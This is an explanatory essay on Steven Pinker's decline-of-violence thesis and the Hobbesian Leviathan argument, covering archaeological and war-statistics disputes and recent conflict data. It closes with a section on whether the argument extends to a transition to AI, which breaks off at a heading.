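# Pinker's decline of violence thesis and the Leviathan argument in AI futures

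## What did Pinker claim, and how is a state supposed to reduce violence?

The decline of violence thesis holds that people today are less likely to be killed by another person than people in almost any earlier period. The psychologist Steven Pinker set it out in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which traces the decline across wars, murders, punishments and the treatment of children. Pinker says the decline has been uneven and is not guaranteed to continue. He considers the state one of its main causes, an idea he takes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another. "Leviathan" is Hobbes's name for a sovereign with a monopoly on legitimate force. Pinker uses it to mean a state that deters violence among its subjects by punishing it.

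The same argument appears in writing about artificial intelligence, often without mention of Pinker. Some writers expect peace to last while AI takes over much of the work people now do. Others want a central power, human or artificial, to keep the peace. Both views depend on what the historical evidence supports and on how punishment is supposed to reduce violence.

### Six declines and five forces

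Pinker groups the evidence into six trends:

- The Pacification Process began about 5,000 years ago, when the first agricultural states suppressed raiding and feuding among the people they ruled. Pinker puts the fall in violent death at roughly fivefold.
- The Civilizing Process, a name he borrows from the sociologist Norbert Elias, is the fall in European homicide between the late Middle Ages and the 20th century, by a factor of ten to fifty.
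- The Humanitarian Revolution took off in the 17th and 18th centuries, with organized movements against slavery, judicial torture, dueling and cruel punishment.
- The Long Peace is the absence of war between great powers, and between developed states generally, since 1945.
- The New Peace is the decline in civil wars, genocides and terrorist attacks since the end of the Cold War. Pinker calls this one tentative.
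- The Rights Revolutions, from the late 1950s on, turned opinion against violence toward ethnic minorities, women, children, gay people and animals.

Pinker then looks for causes outside the trends themselves, since "violence fell because the culture became less violent" explains nothing, and he settles on five. The Leviathan punishes aggressors. Commerce makes other people worth more alive than dead. Feminization, the growing weight of women's interests and values, moves a culture away from glorifying violence. Cosmopolitanism (literacy, travel, mass media) leads people to see through the eyes of strangers and sympathize with more of them. The "escalator of reason" is the growing use of knowledge and argument in human affairs, which lets people see a cycle of violence as a problem to solve. Pinker claims that human nature stayed the same and that new circumstances brought out its peaceable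 side.

### Deaths per person

Pinker acknowledges that modern states have killed far more people than any tribe could, so his thesis depends on counting deaths as a share of the population.

Choosing whether to measure violence by rates or totals is partly a moral decision. Killing 50 percent of a population of one hundred is worse by rate than killing 1 percent of a population of one billion, but it causes 50 deaths rather than ten million. Pinker grants that a victim suffers just as much no matter how many others escape, which is a reason to count totals. He prefers rates because a person who imagines living in another era would want to know their own chances of becoming a victim.

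In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker adds two more arguments for measuring violence by rates rather than totals. A larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays level while the population grows, something must have changed to keep the extra people safe. Using totals also leads to absurd conclusions. Halving the population at constant murder rates would count as a bigger improvement than cutting those rates by a third, and every birth would count as a harm, since any child might become a victim.

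These arguments work against anyone who uses total deaths to measure how well a society protects its members. They are weaker against someone who asks how much destruction people can now cause in a single act, because that question is about totals. Rates also depend on which population is the denominator. Pinker generally divides by the local population for a single place, but he divides by world population when comparing atrocities many centuries apart. Relative to world population, at least nine earlier atrocities may have been worse than the Second World War, though this ranking is part of the wider dispute over war statistics.

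### The aggressor, the victim and the bystander

Hobbes named gain, safety and reputation as the three causes of quarrel. People attack to take what others have. They attack first because they fear that the other side will. They also fight over insults, because someone who lets an insult pass looks weak. Fear of attack produces what Pinker calls the Hobbesian trap. Two neighbors who want nothing from each other can each conclude that the other is afraid and about to attack, and that it is safer to attack first. Threats of retaliation can deter them, but only as long as both believe the threats, so each has to answer every slight. Each also tends to think that only their own attacks are justified, which leads to a feud.

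Pinker's solution involves three parties: an aggressor who wants to prey on a victim, a victim who wants to retaliate, and a bystander who wants to limit the damage their fight does to everyone else. Violence between the first two is war, violence by the bystander against them is law, and the Leviathan theory is essentially that law is better than war. The bystander's penalties cancel the aggressor's gain, so neighbors have less to fear and therefore less need for a fierce reputation. Because the bystander has no stake in who wins, the penalties are also free of the bias that makes each side's revenge excessive.

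Pinker compares the rulers of the first states, which were not neutral, to mafiosi who run a protection racket and to a farmer who stops his animals from killing one another. Raids and feuds only move resources among subjects, and the ruler gains nothing from them and loses subjects. On his account, a ruler's interest in keeping subjects alive is enough reason to suppress feuding, even without benevolence.

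### The pacifist's dilemma

In the last chapter Pinker restates the argument as a game, a relabeled version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma. Each of two sides chooses to stay peaceful or to attack. The payoffs to one side are as follows:

| | The other stays peaceful | The other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay peaceful | 5 | −100 |
| Attack | 10 | −50 |

Pinker says the numbers are arbitrary and denies that they amount to a mathematical model, but the argument depends on their order. Attacking earns 10 instead of 5 against a peaceful neighbor and loses 50 instead of 100 against an aggressor. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack, and each ends up with −50 when each could have had 5. Even a successful conquest leaves the two sides worse off in total, with a combined −90 compared with +10 under mutual peace.

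Now suppose a state imposes the same penalty *p* on every attacker, whatever the other side did. Attacking a peaceful neighbor then yields 10 − *p*, which is less than the 5 from mutual peace once *p* exceeds 5. Above that level, mutual peace is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. But mutual war also remains stable until *p* exceeds 50, because a side that keeps fighting gets −50 − *p*, while one that stops as the other keeps attacking gets −100. When *p* is between 5 and 50, peace is therefore possible but not certain, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

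Suppose one side thinks the other will attack with probability *x*, and the penalty for attacking is *p*. Staying peaceful is then worth 5 − 105*x* on average, and attacking is worth 10 − 60*x* − *p*, so attacking is the better choice when *x* is greater than (*p* − 5)/45. At a penalty of 15, a suspicion of about 22 percent is enough, so the Hobbesian trap remains, though it takes more fear to set it off. The penalty has to reach 50 before no amount of suspicion justifies a first strike.

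Pinker avoids this difficulty by varying the penalty. He suggests making it three times the advantage of attacking over staying peaceful. Against a peaceful neighbor that advantage is 5, so the penalty is 15. Against an aggressor it is 50, so the penalty is 150. Victory is then worth −5 and mutual war −200, and peace is the better choice against either neighbor. This requires a state that can step into a fight already under way and punish both sides ten times as hard as it punishes an unprovoked attack. The state also punishes people who are defending themselves, because the game doesn't record who struck first.

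No state catches every attacker. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a penalty *F* that arrives with probability *q* deters a potential attacker as much as a certain penalty of *q* × *F*. A state that punishes one attack in ten therefore needs a penalty above 50 to make peace stable, and above 500 to end a war that both sides are fighting. Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for punishing more attackers. For example, a penalty of 90 that falls on one attacker in twenty deters less than a penalty of 6 that falls on nine in ten. This fits Pinker's observation that violence can surge when law enforcement retreats, as in police strikes, failed states and hasty decolonization.

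The state must also direct the penalty at aggressors. If it takes 15 points from its subjects whatever they do, peace is worth −10 and victory −5, so attacking is as tempting as before. Pinker makes this point about rulers who brutalize their subjects to stay in power, and concludes that such a state can do as much harm as it prevents.

The other forces change other payoffs. In his illustration, commerce adds 100 to the value of mutual peace. Feminization takes most of the glory out of victory and the humiliation out of defeat. Empathy and reason make each side count the other's losses as its own.

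### Did the first states pacify people?

If Hobbes was right, violent death should have fallen where states appeared. Pinker tests this by social organization instead of by date, because states arose at different times in different places. He draws on burials, where archaeologists look for embedded arrowheads, smashed skulls and the forearm fractures of people warding off a blow, and on the records of anthropologists who lived with non-state peoples. His main figures for the share of all deaths that came from war or other organized killing are these:

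| Population | Share of deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Prehistoric burial sites | 15% on average (range 0–60%) |
| Eight recent hunter-gatherer societies | 14% on average (range 4–30%) |
| Societies mixing hunting and gardening, and other tribes | 24.5% on average |
| Cities and empires of pre-Columbian Mexico | 5% |
| Europe's wars, 17th century | 2% |
| Wars, first half of the 20th century | 3% |
| World, 20th century, including genocides and man-made famines | 3% |

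Non-state societies also had higher yearly rates of death in war. Across 27 of these societies, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. Over the 20th century, including both world wars, Germany lost 144 per 100,000 a year and Russia lost 135.

Pinker admits that the table mixes graves, ethnographers' tallies and rough estimates. For a cleaner comparison he turns to the economists Richard Steckel and John Wallis, who examined 900 skeletons of Native Americans who had died before Columbus arrived. Signs of violent injury appeared in 13.4 percent of the hunter-gatherers and 2.7 percent of the city dwellers. This is the most direct support for the fivefold fall, but the figures are for injuries, and elsewhere in the book Pinker restates the result as a fall in violent deaths. The two groups also differed in many ways besides government.

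Comparing the same people before and after a government took control gives better evidence for the mechanism. The murder rate among the !Kung of the Kalahari fell by a third after Botswana took control of their territory. An Auyana man in New Guinea said that life had improved under Australian rule because he could leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. Such cases are few, and they involve modern governments with police and courts, so they provide little evidence about the rule of Sumerian or Aztec kings. Pinker himself thinks that the first states subjected people to tyranny.

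### The dispute over the burial sites

In *Pinker's List*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson (2013) examined the 21 prehistoric cases behind the 15 percent average and rejected seven. One, in Niger, had no violent deaths. Three had a single violent death each, which could as easily have been a murder as an act of war. The other three were duplicates, because Pinker had merged two earlier compilations and counted material from Brittany, Denmark and California twice.

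Three of the seven deleted cases had rates of 2.3 percent or lower, and the remaining fourteen average about 17 percent on the rates that Ferguson lists, which is higher than Pinker's figure. The stronger objection is that those fourteen overrepresent unusually violent places, and at least one of their rates is disputed. The top entry, at 60 percent, is Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed at least 486 villagers in the largest single massacre that archaeologists have recovered anywhere. The next, at 40.7 percent, is Jebel Sahaba on the Nile. Excavators there found 24 of 59 skeletons with stone pieces that they took for parts of weapons, but a later specialist accepted only 4 violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons. A similar cemetery just across the river had one likely victim in 39. Several other entries come from the Pacific coast of North America, which has the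 most violent long archaeological record on the continent. The list omits the southern Great Plains, where one skeleton in 173 from before 500 CE has signs of a violent death.

A massacre site records how people died on one day, so averaging it with cemeteries that filled up over centuries does not give the death rate of any real population.

Ferguson mainly disputes the idea that humans evolved to make war, but Pinker's argument about states doesn't depend on that idea. It requires only that the risk of violent death be higher outside states than inside them. Ferguson also holds, however, that there was once no war, and that war grew as societies became larger, more settled and more hierarchical. If so, the first states may have reduced violence from a fairly recent peak, and we can infer little from that peak about the long period of foraging before it.

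Pinker replied to this school of critics in Why Evolution Is True's *Steve Pinker demolishes John Horgan's view of war* (2016), a response to a science journalist who had called war a recent invention. He did not go through Ferguson's sites. He referred readers to later reviews by the historian Azar Gat and the primatologist Richard Wrangham, and argued that one can define prehistoric war out of existence only by leaving out feuds, raids and individual homicides. That is a fair answer for the Leviathan theory, since a state suppresses feuds and murders as well as raids. Counting individual homicides would put Ferguson's three single killings back on the list, though not the duplicates or the site in Niger, where nobody died violently. Pinker also asked how a "scattershot" record from thinly spread bands could be overwhelming evidence for anything, a question that also applies to his own 15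 percent figure.

Living foragers are uncertain evidence of how violent people were before states. *Scott on Diamond (and Pinker)* (Bertram, 2013) summarizes a review by the political scientist James C. Scott, who objects that states have pushed surviving hunter-gatherers to the margins and changed them profoundly, so they are no guide to the distant past. Bertram was not fully persuaded. Pinker agrees that these groups are unrepresentative but suspects that they understate past violence, because people in deserts and frozen wastes can avoid one another, while ancestors in richer country may have had more to fight over. Scott also objects that states did not arise as a response to violence, but this largely doesn't apply to Pinker's book, which describes the first states as protection rackets.

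Later estimates have not supported the 15 percent figure. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson noted that a new study attributed about 2 percent of deaths in Old World Paleolithic and early New World populations to killings. Violence Trends' *Violence Before Agriculture* re-estimated killing before farming. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe praised its caution but called the underlying data on war deaths "exceptionally fragile". The safest reading is that some non-state societies were far more violent than any modern state, but that nobody knows how typical they were.

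### Is it the state, or just the size?

Two papers from 2017 accept that a smaller share of people die in war in states, but dispute the reason. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared yearly war deaths in chimpanzee communities, non-state human societies and countries that fought in the world wars. Larger populations lost a smaller share of their members, whatever the type of society.

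Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) found in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* that the number of people who fight grows as a power of the population, and casualties grow as a power of the number who fight. If the first exponent is below 1, the share of people who fight falls as the population grows. For example, with an exponent of 0.75, chosen only for illustration, if a band of 100 people has 25 fighters, a society of one million has 25,000, which is 2.5 percent of its people instead of 25 percent. Once they allowed for this scaling, Oka and colleagues found no difference between small-scale and state societies in how much they invest in conflict or how lethal it is, according to the summary that New Savanna (2018) reprints. In a passage that appears in Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), they suggest that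 the falling share may simply reflect logistics and population rather than better or worse angels.

In Scientific American's *Steven Pinker: This Is History's Most Peaceful Time*, Pinker responded that Falk and Hildebolt misdescribe their own data. Their scaling result also does not contradict his claim about individual risk, because a member of a larger society is still less likely to die in war, whatever the reason. He also did not claim that citizens of states are gentler by nature.

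The result does weaken the inference that the Leviathan caused low death rates, because large populations and states nearly always occur together and a comparison across societies cannot separate their effects. They may not be fully separate causes. When a ruler joins a thousand feuding villages into one kingdom, the villages become a large population partly because the ruler has stopped them from raiding one another.

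### Skeletons over time

Studying one region as its states developed avoids some of these problems. *Violence trends in the ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (2023), by Joerg Baten, Giacomo Benati and Arkadiusz Sołtysiak, compiles evidence of skull injuries and weapon wounds from more than 3,500 skeletons. Violence peaked in the Chalcolithic, about 4500 to 3300 BCE, when towns were growing and the first states were forming. It fell steadily through the Early and Middle Bronze Age, to about 1500 BCE, as city-states and kingdoms became established. It then rose again from the Late Bronze Age through the Iron Age, until about 400 BCE.

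The first half of that curve fits Pinker's thesis, and the peak before it fits Ferguson's view that war grew with settled and unequal societies. The last part is hard for any simple version of the Leviathan theory to explain, because states still existed after 1500 BCE. Several collapsed around 1200 BCE, which Pinker could count as a Leviathan failing, but the later centuries also include the Assyrian Empire, one of the strongest and most warlike states the region had seen. A ruler who stops villagers from feuding can still send them to fight another ruler, and we can't tell from a fractured skull which kind of violence caused it. The sample is also small, with roughly one skeleton for every three years across a region that stretches from Turkey to Iran.

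In a newer study, *Violence as a lens to Viking societies*, Jan Bill and colleagues (2024) compared skeletons from two neighboring societies of the same period, Viking Age Norway and Denmark. Weapon injuries were much more common in Norway, where central authority was weaker and swords were far more plentiful. In Denmark, which had stronger rulers, more of the violence looked like formal execution. This fits the model of aggressor, victim and bystander, which predicts less killing between subjects and more of it by the authority above them. However, with only two countries and a small number of graves, the study cannot rule out that other differences between the countries explain the pattern.

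## Do the war statistics show that the world has become more peaceful?

The evidence on the first states mostly concerns killing among people who lived under one ruler. Modern states have no ruler above them, and one war between them can kill more people than centuries of feuding. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which the median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. War deaths follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up most of the total, so averages from past data are unreliable. Several decades without an extreme war may mean that the danger has fallen, or only that people have been lucky.

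### Taleb's objection and Pinker's reply

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb attributed the long peace to luck in his essay "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion". He accused Pinker of drawing conclusions about war from the fall in crime, which confuses two scales of violence, since a man with a knife can kill only a few people but a decision to use nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions. He compared Pinker's book to the economist Ben Bernanke's theory that economic life had become more stable, which was popular until the crisis of 2007.

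In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast, and needs an explanation whether or not it lasts. Four of his six trends do not concern war, and he doubted that even Taleb expected slave auctions to return suddenly. He added that wars can become less likely while the worst imaginable war becomes deadlier.

Pinker thought luck was an unlikely explanation because conquest of territory had almost disappeared, conscription and military spending as a share of GDP had fallen, and developed states had stopped planning wars against one another. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on counting rare wars, but it concerns intentions and preparations, which governments can reverse.

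Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, reject separating the frequency of war from its worst case. Extreme events almost entirely determine the average of a fat-tailed distribution, so uncertainty about the extremes makes the average uncertain too. They compare saying that violence has fallen, but perhaps not the risk of catastrophe, to calling a school shooter virtuous except during the shooting. They also cite the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and wondered how much moral feelings had contributed.

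They are right that expected deaths can rise even as wars become rarer. If wars become half as frequent but three times as deadly on average, expected deaths rise by half. But frequency and severity are different quantities, and we can have good evidence about how often wars start and hardly any about how large they could become. Pinker had already conceded that no single number can sum up the expected damage of future wars. His broader thesis, that people now run a lower risk of violent death, is harder to defend because that risk includes wars that have not happened.

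### How large is the average war?

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts from 1 to 2015 AD that each caused more than 3,000 military and civilian casualties combined. Following earlier work, they included mass killing by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's.

Cirillo and Taleb first rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, which treats deaths as a share of humanity, as Pinker does. The Second World War killed about 73 million of 2.3 billion people, equivalent to 228 million in 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China killed perhaps 13 million of 240 million, equivalent to 389 million. They warn that the rebellion's real toll could be ten times smaller, because historians inferred it from tax censuses and the rebellion may have left fewer tax collectors to count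 people.

The next step deals with an upper limit. The standard tools for fat tails assume that an event can be of any size, but no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale with the function

φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* × log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)),

where *Y* is the rescaled death toll, *L* the smallest conflict under study and *H* the world population. This hardly changes the wars in the record: the Second World War moves from 228 to about 231 million. A war that killed half of humanity would move from 3.6 to about 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would become infinitely large.

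Cirillo and Taleb then fit a curve to the conflicts above a threshold, which they set at 145,000 deaths for the rescaled data. The curve's tail parameter, ξ, measures how slowly wars become rarer as their size increases. The chance that a war exceeds a large size *K* falls in proportion to *K*^(−1/ξ), and their estimates of ξ range from 1.50 for raw deaths to 1.59 for rescaled ones. At 1.5, wars ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so they add about twice as much to the average death toll, and the next tenfold increase in size doubles the contribution again. If ξ is above 1, these contributions keep growing, so the average would be infinite without an upper limit on the size of a war.

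The limit makes the average finite, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate it by converting the fitted curve back to the original scale. They call this estimate of the true average size of a conflict the shadow mean. For conflicts above the 145,000 threshold, it is 36.9 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 17.7 million. The exact figure deserves little weight, since putting the published parameters into the paper's formula gives only about 30 million. The finding of a fat tail is more robust. When they resampled their data 100,000 times, ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5 percent of the samples.

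The shadow mean is a warning about the size of the risk, but it does not measure change over time, because it comes from a single curve fitted to two thousand years of conflicts. Calculating it also requires extending that curve far beyond the data, in which no conflict killed more than 19 percent of humanity.

### Sixty years without a very large war

To look for trends, Cirillo and Taleb examine the time between conflicts. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came on average 93 years apart in the raw figures and 35 years apart in the rescaled ones. They argue that sixty years without such a conflict is far too short to show that the risk has fallen.

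If these conflicts arrive at random and the risk never changes, the probability of none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average wait. For sixty years, that probability is about 52 percent with the raw average and 18 percent with the rescaled one. Cirillo and Taleb do not publish these two percentages, but both follow from the averages they report. The probability would fall below the usual 5 percent standard only after about 105 years without such a conflict on the rescaled figures, or 279 years on the raw ones.

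The raw average exaggerates how long we should expect to wait for such a war today, because it includes many centuries when the world had too few people for 5 million deaths to be likely. Rescaling corrects this but makes it unclear whether the sixty years were quiet. In 1950, a rescaled toll of 5 million corresponds to only about 1.8 million actual deaths, and some estimates for the Korean War exceed that. The data set also includes killing under Mao, so the answer depends on how one dates and counts those deaths. *No peace in our time?*, a critique on a discussion forum, argues that the rescaled figures predict a very large war after 1945, and that none came unless one accepts the highest toll for Korea. It concludes that Cirillo and Taleb failed to disprove the Long Peace, though the Long Peace could still be wrong.

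Failing to detect a trend does not show that there is none, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this when they write that their data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. Elsewhere in the paper, they go further than their tests support and conclude that humanity has been as violent as usual for 500 years. They found that large conflicts since 1500 are consistent with a constant rate, but the same data could also be consistent with a moderate recent decline. The economist Spagat also notes that they use "long peace" for the decline of war in general, although the term originally referred to great powers.

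### Could a constant process produce the postwar lull?

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested the lull directly, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in Correlates of War, the database that most of these studies use. Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

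Clauset then simulated war histories using a stationary process, one whose underlying probabilities stay the same even if its outcomes cluster by chance. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. A lull like the postwar one, with five or fewer large wars in at least 64 years, had a probability of 0.62. A cluster like the one between 1914 and 1939 had a probability of 0.11.

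The 0.62 is high partly because the lull can fall anywhere in the simulated record. Clauset's counts imply an average of about 8.5 large wars in 64 years, and a simple calculation that assumes a constant rate gives about a 15 percent chance of five or fewer in a single 64-year period chosen in advance. Scholars did not choose 1945 in advance, so it is reasonable for Clauset to count lulls at any date, but they had reasons other than the number of wars to suspect a change in 1945.

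Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years from 2003 before we could distinguish it from luck. A complete absence of large wars would shorten the wait by only a few decades. He concludes that the process that produces wars may have changed after 1945, but not dramatically. He also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, a worldwide test could find no change even if Pinker's narrower claim about developed states was true.

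The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, reports that he compared the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that both followed the same curve. This result concerns how large wars become, not how often they start.

In their 2025 paper, Clauset and colleagues propose a reason for the fat tail. They treat each year's battle deaths as the previous year's deaths multiplied by an escalation factor. In civil wars since 1946, deaths have been about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. If more intense fighting is assumed, the model also reproduces the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years.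 On this account, the next war could become enormous even if wars became rarer. However, the direct evidence on interstate wars covers only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts.

### Did the pattern change around 1950?

A changepoint analysis looks for dates that divide the record into periods with different distributions, with a penalty for each extra date to avoid treating noise as change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) tested their method on artificial fat-tailed data before applying it to wars of all kinds, including civil and colonial wars. In the raw Correlates of War data, they found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Across two databases, with and without adjusting for population, the breaks clustered around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and 1994. Using Cirillo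 and Taleb's transformation made little difference.

This is better evidence for an unusually violent period between 1910 and 1950 than for a decline over centuries. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that follows a very large deviation, and almost any series does look calm just after its peak. The changepoint results suggest that the drop was not only an illusion, but they do not show that the postwar world was calmer than the 19th century.

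In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen analyzed the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset. They modeled the sizes of all the wars instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely changepoint. The date is uncertain. The team had earlier settled on 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War were also possible.

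Two papers from 2026 add assumptions to try to extract more information from the same few wars. *Pi-Change* gives its algorithm 1914 and 1939 as likely dates of change, and finds support for a "long peace" or a "great violence". *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* combines battle deaths with the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books, on the strong assumption that both changed at the same time. Because the results depend on these assumptions, neither paper provides independent confirmation.

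Better data make a bigger difference. For the 19th century, Correlates of War counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Its interstate list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. An average of 1.34 of these wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun over the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few at an unchanged rate is below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 battle deaths, about 40 would have been expected at the old rate and 28 occurred, and the probability of so few is about 3 percent. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown in the largest quarter of wars.

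That last result means little, because the test is poor at detecting changes in the frequency of rare events. Even for wars above the median size, Spagat and colleagues calculate that the test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a real 30 percent fall in frequency. Their positive results also deserve less weight, because they chose 1950 as the dividing line after earlier studies of many of the same wars had suggested it.

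### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Clauset and Braumoeller looked mainly at large wars, where a real decline is hardest to detect, while Spagat and colleagues found their clearest decline in the number of wars of all sizes. The results also depend on whether deaths are divided by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 civil and interstate wars and, with this adjustment, estimated a probability of at least 0.66 that the risk of death in battle fell after 1947. With raw deaths, the average probability of a decline never exceeded 0.37.

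Clauset avoids dividing by world population because it has grown so fast that doing so nearly always produces a decline. Dividing this way also assumes that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. This is a good objection if we want to know what causes wars, but it is weaker against Pinker's question of how likely a person is to die in one.

The studies also differ in what they treat as the default. Clauset assumes that nothing changed and tests whether the data rule that out, which they rarely could with so few large wars. A changepoint analysis selects the description that fits best, and it can select a modest change even when chance could also explain the data. The most likely reading is that conventional wars have started less often since about 1950. We have no good evidence on whether the very largest wars have become less likely.

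### The record through 2025

Most of these data sets end between 2003 and 2011, and conflict has increased since then. *UCDP*, a June 2026 release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the program's records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, compared with about 187,000 in 2024 according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of these deaths, and deliberate attacks on civilians for about 76,500. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, also uses Uppsala data but gives a total of more than 255,000, so even recent counts differ by several percent.

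The Uppsala total comes to 3.0 deaths per 100,000 people, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. The table compares this rate with earlier peaks, where each rate is the death toll divided by the world population and the length of the war. The world war figures use the middle estimates in Cirillo and Taleb, and the Korean figures use the Project Mars range.

| Period | Deaths counted | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
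| --- | --- | --- |
| First World War | 15.4 million | about 200 |
| Second World War | 73 million | about 530 |
| Korean War | 544,000–718,000 (battle deaths only) | about 7–9 |
| 2024 | 187,000 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The Korean figure leaves out civilians, while the 2025 figure includes massacres and fighting between gangs. Without those two categories, the 2025 rate is about 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people. The death rate in 2025 was therefore far lower than in the Korean War years or the world wars.

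The Long Peace still holds in its narrowest sense, because none of the eight interstate conflicts was between great powers. But Pinker's reasons for thinking it was more than luck have become weaker. He cited the near disappearance of conquest, and he gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of a war that had become less likely. Russia has since invaded Ukraine and seized territory. Whether the Long Peace between developed states has ended depends on whether Ukraine counts as a developed state.

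The war in Ukraine alone changes little in the statistical tests. The postwar pattern that Clauset projects forward already allows for a large war every 12.8 years, so this war fits within it. In 2023, Spagat and colleagues placed it among the largest quarter of wars since 1800 and argued that it could not reverse their results by itself.

The New Peace, which Pinker always called tentative, has done worse. Thirteen conflicts each caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in 2025, the most since 1992, and attacks on civilians killed more people than in any year since 1994. The number of conflicts alone would overstate the reversal, because a border clash with 25 deaths counts as much as the war in Ukraine, but deaths have risen too. The post-Cold War decline that Pinker described has therefore stopped, and on several measures reversed. The Uppsala researchers link the rise partly to the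 United States turning against the international order it built. That would fit a Leviathan theory in which American power had deterred other states, but one of the researchers, Therese Pettersson, told NPR that the data cannot establish a direct causal link to specific US policy changes.

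## Can past declines in violence be projected through an AI transition?

An AI transition is the period in which AI takes over much of the economic, military and administrative work that people do now. Anyone who expects peace to last through it assumes that violence fell, that certain causes made it fall, and that those causes will keep working. Pinker argues for the first two claims, but the third is a separate matter because AI could change the conditions those causes depend on.

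### What Pinker predicts

In his FAQ, as in his reply to Taleb, Pinker separates the past decline from any forecast and calls them "different claims". The forecasts he does make are limited, and none concerns AI. He expects that slavery, the burning of heretics and wars between developed states will not return any time soon. He thinks capital punishment, violence against women and the beating of children will probably keep declining, unevenly and over decades, because international shaming campaigns have usually worked in the long run. He declines to predict terrorism, civil wars or wars involving non-democracies because they depend too much on individuals.

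One question in Pinker's FAQ is about the turkey that, on the eve of Thanksgiving, admires its 364 days of peace with the farmer. He replies that war does not build up like pressure, so a long peace does not make war more likely. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a war is overdue, but it misses the more troubling point that the turkey's record, though accurate, contains no information about why the farmer feeds it. Pinker's explanations for the decline in violence therefore matter more for a forecast than his graphs of it.

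Pinker is less careful about nuclear weapons. He argues that 67 years without their use suggest that the likelihood of use is very small. He also writes that technology and ideology periodically create new forms of violence, and that people have reduced them each time. This is the closest he comes to a general forecast, but in those cases people recovered after the damage was done. Nobody could recover from a disaster that killed everyone, and the historical record can't include one because nobody would be alive to read it.

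### Who extends the argument to AI?

Few published works extend Pinker's trends to AI. Writers who are optimistic about peace with AI more often rely on a particular cause of peace. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, that shared law matters more than shared values for peace with future robots. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their case for peace on trade.

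In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker bases his own argument about AI more on engineering and psychology than on the history of war. He expects people to develop AI gradually, test it and adjust it for safety, as they do with other technologies. In his chapter on threats to humanity's survival, he treats the genuine ones as problems to solve.

*A detailed critique of one section*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the existential-risk scholar Émile Torres, goes through Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence. Torres accepts that violence has declined but argues that the potential for global disaster can be at its highest in history even when rates of violence are at their lowest. People have no track record of surviving engineered pandemics or machines more capable than themselves. Torres also objects that Pinker presents the debate as optimists against pessimists, although many scholars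 who worry about extinction are enthusiastic about technology.

Much of the critique concerns quotations and citations, which do not affect the forecast. Its point about track records does affect the forecast, but a missing record is a reason for uncertainty and does not show that the danger is large.

### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

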